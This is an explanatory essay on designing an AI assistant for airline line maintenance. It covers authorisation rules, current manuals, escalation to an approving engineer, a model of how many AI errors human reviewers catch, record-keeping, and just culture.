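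This step fails if people share a login. The tablet at the gate might stay logged in all day as "Line Maintenance 2" because typing a code in gloves is slow. If Ana picks it up, the software treats her as a mechanic, and if Ben records a repair on it, the record won't show who did it. A shared account should show only the fault message until someone logs in personally. Chloe should also have to identify herself again when she signs, so that nobody else can sign as her on a tablet she has put down. The airline needs to make the personal login quick, or staff will go back to sharing.

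### One rule for every action

The software next fetches the user's authorisations from the official record, which the people who issue them keep up to date. It does not rely on the staff directory or last night's copy. Ordinary software, not the language model, then applies one rule:

$$\text{allow}=I\land R\land K\land T\land L\land D\land M\land A$$

| Condition | True if |
|---|---|
| *I*, identity | A personal login identifies one user |
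| *R*, role | A role active in this session includes the requested action |
| *K*, task | The user's authorisation covers this kind of work |
| *T*, type | It covers this aircraft type, including its engines |
| *L*, location | It covers this airport, and the aircraft is there |
| *D*, date | The user's licence and authorisation are valid now |
| *M*, maintenance data | The current approved procedure for this aircraft is available |
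| *A*, approval | Another person with the necessary authority has approved this exact action |

A condition counts as met if the action does not need it. Ana needs only *I* and *R* to learn about the delay. Ben can record a repair without *A*, but he cannot close the defect until Chloe approves the work. Her release needs no further approval unless the airline requires an independent inspection, for example because she did the repair herself.

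If the software cannot establish whether a condition is true, it should treat the condition as false and report that it could not check it. Chloe needs to respond differently to the message "Your authorisation has expired" than to "The training database is not responding".

If Chloe's authorisation expired at midnight, the software blocks the release, shows her the expiry date and sends the job to the next engineer on duty. It also alerts the people who issue authorisations. Chloe can still read the diagnosis and advise Ben. The software should not offer her a one-day extension, even if departure is close, but it could warn her two months before her authorisation expires.

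### The current procedure

Ben's request passes, and the software opens the troubleshooting task for this aircraft. Under the FAA guidance, a US airline's electronic manual must display the date of its last revision where the user can see it immediately. The content should also be identical for all users on every device. The assistant can therefore enlarge the text for Ben or open it at the right step, but it should not reword it for him, because he and Chloe might then work from different versions of the same instruction.

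The assistant's copy of the manual may be out of date, so the software should compare the copy's revision date with the one in the manual system before it displays anything. If the dates differ, it should take the page from the manual system. If it cannot reach that system, it should show no procedure. A printout Ben carries can also be out of date, as the FAA points out. The airline should archive old versions because an investigator may need to know what the page said on the day.

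Ben's screen shows the approved task separately from the assistant's own suggestion that the fluid-level sensor has failed. The assistant links this suggestion to two maintenance entries from August, when the same sensor gave false warnings. If it had found no such evidence, it should have said that it did not know and referred Ben to a person. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) contains similar advice. This discussion paper draws on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals and is not presented as a consensus.

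The suggestion is reasonable but wrong. Ben follows the approved task, reads the gauge on the fluid reservoir and finds that the level really is low. He then sees fluid seeping from a pipe fitting. Replacing the sensor would have left the leak unrepaired. Ben records both findings and rejects the suggestion.

### Finding an approver

At 14:10 the software sends Ben's findings to Chloe, who is listed on the duty roster. It sends them only to her because alerting every engineer at once could lead each to assume that another had responded. She accepts two minutes later, and Ben can see that she has.

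She might instead have been inside another aircraft's wheel bay, unable to hear her phone. After three minutes without an answer, the request should go to the second engineer on the roster, and then to the shift manager. The manager can call in an engineer or delay the flight but cannot sign. If no engineer is available, the aircraft stays where it is. An emergency override is not justified, because a parked aircraft can wait and the minimum equipment list does not allow this one to leave with a leak.

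A tired engineer most needs the approval rule as departure approaches, which is when the airline may be tempted to relax it. The airline would do better to tell Ana at 14:13 that nobody has accepted the job, so that she can stop boarding.

### Approving without reading

Ben replaces the seal in the fitting, refills the system and runs the leak test. He finishes at 14:48, eight minutes after the flight should have left. Under the FAA guidance, the signing process should give Chloe a chance to review the record, make clear what she is attesting to, and apply her signature only to what she can review. But with 180 passengers waiting, she could still scroll to the bottom and sign in four seconds without reading the record.

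The software could require her to enter something she can learn only by checking the aircraft. She would read the gauge herself and enter the level before seeing Ben's figure. If the two figures differ, the release stops until she and Ben find out why. A compulsory thirty-second wait would not help much, since she could sit through it without checking anything.

This takes a couple of minutes. It does not prove that she looked at the fitting, but it adds a reading that comes from neither Ben nor the assistant.

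According to Gaube and colleagues, such a reviewer must have the right information available, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to intervene, and intervention must be practical in the circumstances. They also warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. For example, if an airline ranked its engineers by how fast they released aircraft, Chloe would have an incentive to skip the gauge.

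### Losing the connection

If the airport's network fails at 14:52, the software can no longer confirm Chloe's authorisation, so it blocks the electronic release. She still has her authority and can sign a paper release if the airline has a procedure for it. The FAA asks for backups of records and manuals, and the Flight Safety Foundation wants organisations to train staff in their fallback procedures. Chloe's fallback might be a paper form and a list, printed that morning, of who may release which aircraft. When the network returns, someone enters the release in the system with the time she signed it and the time of entry.

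If Chloe pressed "sign" just as the network failed, the tablet might hold her signature and send it twenty minutes later, after Ben had noticed a second leak. The software should discard any signature it could not deliver and ask her to sign again.

### How many errors reviewers can catch

Chloe had one request to deal with, but the assistant might handle 400 a day across the airline, too many for reviewers to give each one this much attention. The figures below are assumptions. The assistant answers 2% of requests wrongly, or eight a day. The software escalates 15% of requests, or 60 a day, and at six minutes each, the reviews take six hours. Half of the errors are among the escalated requests, and reviewers catch 70% of those errors.

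With *N* requests, a share *e* of wrong answers, a share *s* of the errors among escalated requests and a catch rate *c*, the number of errors that get through is

$$N\,e\,(1-s\,c)=400\times0.02\times(1-0.5\times0.7)=5.2$$

About five of the eight errors therefore pass, despite six hours of review. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Review time per day | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
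| As above | 6 hours | 5.2 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | 6 hours | 4.4 |
| Reviewers catch 45% | 6 hours | 6.2 |
| Escalated requests contain 80% of the errors | 6 hours | 3.5 |
| 30% escalated, containing 75% of the errors | 12 hours | 3.8 |
| The same 30%, but 3 minutes each and reviewers catch 40% | 6 hours | 5.6 |
| Everything escalated | 40 hours | 2.4 |
| Only 1% of answers wrong | 6 hours | 2.6 |

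Four errors never reach the reviewers, so even perfect reviewers would miss them. Escalating twice as many requests catches 1.4 more errors a day but takes another six hours of review. If the airline doubles the escalations without adding staff, it may end up worse off. With three minutes per request, reviewers would have to catch at least 47% of the errors they saw to match the original result. The 45% in the table is the rate at which very experienced radiologists chose the right category when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, so the assumed 70% catch rate may be optimistic.

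The software could choose better requests to escalate, without adding review time, by prioritising answers that lack a source, conflict with a mechanic's measurement or could do serious harm if wrong. The original assumption that escalated requests contain half the errors is already generous, since a random 15% of requests would contain only 15% of them. The airline could estimate the real share by also checking 20 of the other 340 answers each day. This would take two hours a day and, on these figures, find an error about every four days if the checkers recognised it.

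In theory, improving the assistant saves the most effort. Halving its error rate would halve the errors that get past reviewers, but reviewers who rarely see a mistake may become less watchful.

Daily totals also don't show queues. If 20 of the 60 escalated requests arrive between six and seven in the morning, a single reviewer needs two hours for them, and the last one waits nearly an hour, which is longer than Ben had before departure. The airline should plan its staffing around the busiest hour, or no approver will be free when several flights need one.

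An error that gets past review may still be caught before it reaches an aircraft. The wrong suggestion about the sensor never went to a reviewer as a doubtful answer, but Ben caught it because he followed the approved task. A wrong torque value would be harder for him to notice.

### What the record must hold

Suppose the same fitting leaks in flight three weeks later. An investigator would need a fuller record than "seal replaced, aircraft released 15:01" to find out whether Ben used the current version of the leak test and whether Chloe saw its result.

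| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:01 | Aircraft registration and gate; Ben's login and his question, word for word |
| 14:01 | His active role, his authorisations at that moment and the result for each condition in the rule |
| 14:02 | The task and its revision date; the documents retrieved; the assistant's version, settings and exact answer |
| 14:09 | The gauge reading and the leak; Ben's rejection of the suggested cause |
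| 14:10–14:12 | The request to Chloe, with the times of delivery and acceptance |
| 14:48 | The new seal's part number; the leak test's pressure, duration and result |
| 14:55 | Chloe's own gauge reading and what her screen showed |
| 15:01 | The statement she signed, her reason and her signature |

Much of this follows the FAA guidance, under which a record should include the type of event, when and where it took place, who was involved and any signature the rules require. *AI Considerations* (Ray, 2026), a set of slides from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority for companies that design aircraft, suggests additions for AI, including who ran the model and why, its version and configuration, and the human review of its output. If AI informed a decision, the record should state this explicitly.

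A language model can answer the same question differently the next time, so the record needs the answer Ben saw as well as the version number. It should also include refusals and unanswered alerts, which might show that a mechanic on a busier night had waited nine minutes for an engineer to respond.

Ray warns that "the tool suggested it" can become a rationale for a decision. Chloe should give a reason an investigator can test, such as "no leak after ten minutes at full pressure".

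If Ben leaves out the leak test result, the software should not accept Chloe's signature. If someone notices the gap the next day, nobody should fill it in from memory as though Ben had written it at 14:48. Under the FAA guidance, users should not be able to edit a signed record, and a correction that supersedes it should invalidate the old signature. The airline would keep the original, add a dated correction and get a new signature. If the missing result cannot be recovered, someone may have to repeat the test. The software should also save each entry as it is made, so that a crash loses only the latest step.

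A record this detailed has drawbacks. *Preventing Baseless Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, from the repair stations' trade body ARSA, describes an objection that ARSA and the Aircraft Electronics Association made to a draft of the FAA guidance. They argued that the draft created requirements with no basis in the aviation rules. An airline that chooses to record more than the law requires should know which question each entry would help answer, and must decide how long to keep the entries and who may read them. A draft European standard on AI logging, *prEN 18229-1*, has sections on retention, protection and privacy as well as on the events to log.

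### Surveillance and just culture

Ben may not want his managers to know that he asked a basic question about seals at three in the morning. The log would also show how long Chloe spent on each page and how often Ana asked for information her role does not allow. If managers used this to rank people, staff would probably ask the assistant less and ask one another more, in private messages that investigators would not see. The Flight Safety Foundation shares this concern and wants organisations to set limits on the use of such data before they introduce a tool, and to prevent the data from being used inappropriately for discipline.

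Aviation already has a principle for this, called just culture. Front-line staff should not be punished for actions and decisions consistent with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. The European Union (2014) gave the principle legal force in Regulation 376/2014, its law on reporting safety occurrences. Organisations may not use information from these reports to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not penalise the reporter, or anyone the report mentions, based on what the reporter said, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

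If Chloe realises the next day that she signed with the wrong aircraft's page open, she can report it without fear of losing her job over an honest mistake. The airline can then find out why the software opened the wrong page. Without her report, the same thing might happen to another engineer.

This reply to the surveillance objection is incomplete because the regulation protects occurrence reports and does not mention automatic logs. If a manager found Chloe's mistake in the log before she reported it, the regulation might not protect her.

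Airlines have faced this problem with flight data, which aircraft record whether or not a pilot reports anything. European airlines must monitor the data from their larger aeroplanes, and the rule quoted in EASA's guidance requires the programme to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. Under the Civil Aviation Authority of Oman's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist* (2026), for example, managers and crew representatives sign an agreement on the programme's aims, who may see the data, and how long the airline keeps it. The airline must also define when it may withdraw confidentiality, for instance after gross negligence.

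The assistant's log could have a similar agreement, but Chloe's release cannot be anonymous, because she is accountable for it. The airline could therefore keep two sets of records. The release, the test results and the signatures would carry names and be open to anyone who manages the aircraft's airworthiness. The questions people asked and the time they spent reading would go into a restricted log, which safety investigators could open after an incident. Managers would see only totals from this log, such as the number of approvals that took less than ten seconds.

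Those totals may be better evidence about the airline than about its engineers. The ATCEUC's *European Just Culture Declaration*, a non-binding text published by air traffic controllers' unions, makes organisations responsible for giving staff suitable tools, training and procedures. If every engineer on the night shift approves work in seconds, the airline should look at its staffing before it blames anyone. A detailed log could also clear Chloe if it showed that her screen never displayed the failed test.

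Staff still have to believe that the airline will keep to the agreement. The European Commission reviewed the regulation and found that organisations were submitting more occurrence reports, and more complete ones, but that the just-culture provisions had been hard to put into practice. The airline also cannot promise that its log will never reach a court. The European Union left national criminal law in place, so if the repaired fitting caused an accident, a prosecutor might ask to see what Ben and Chloe had typed.
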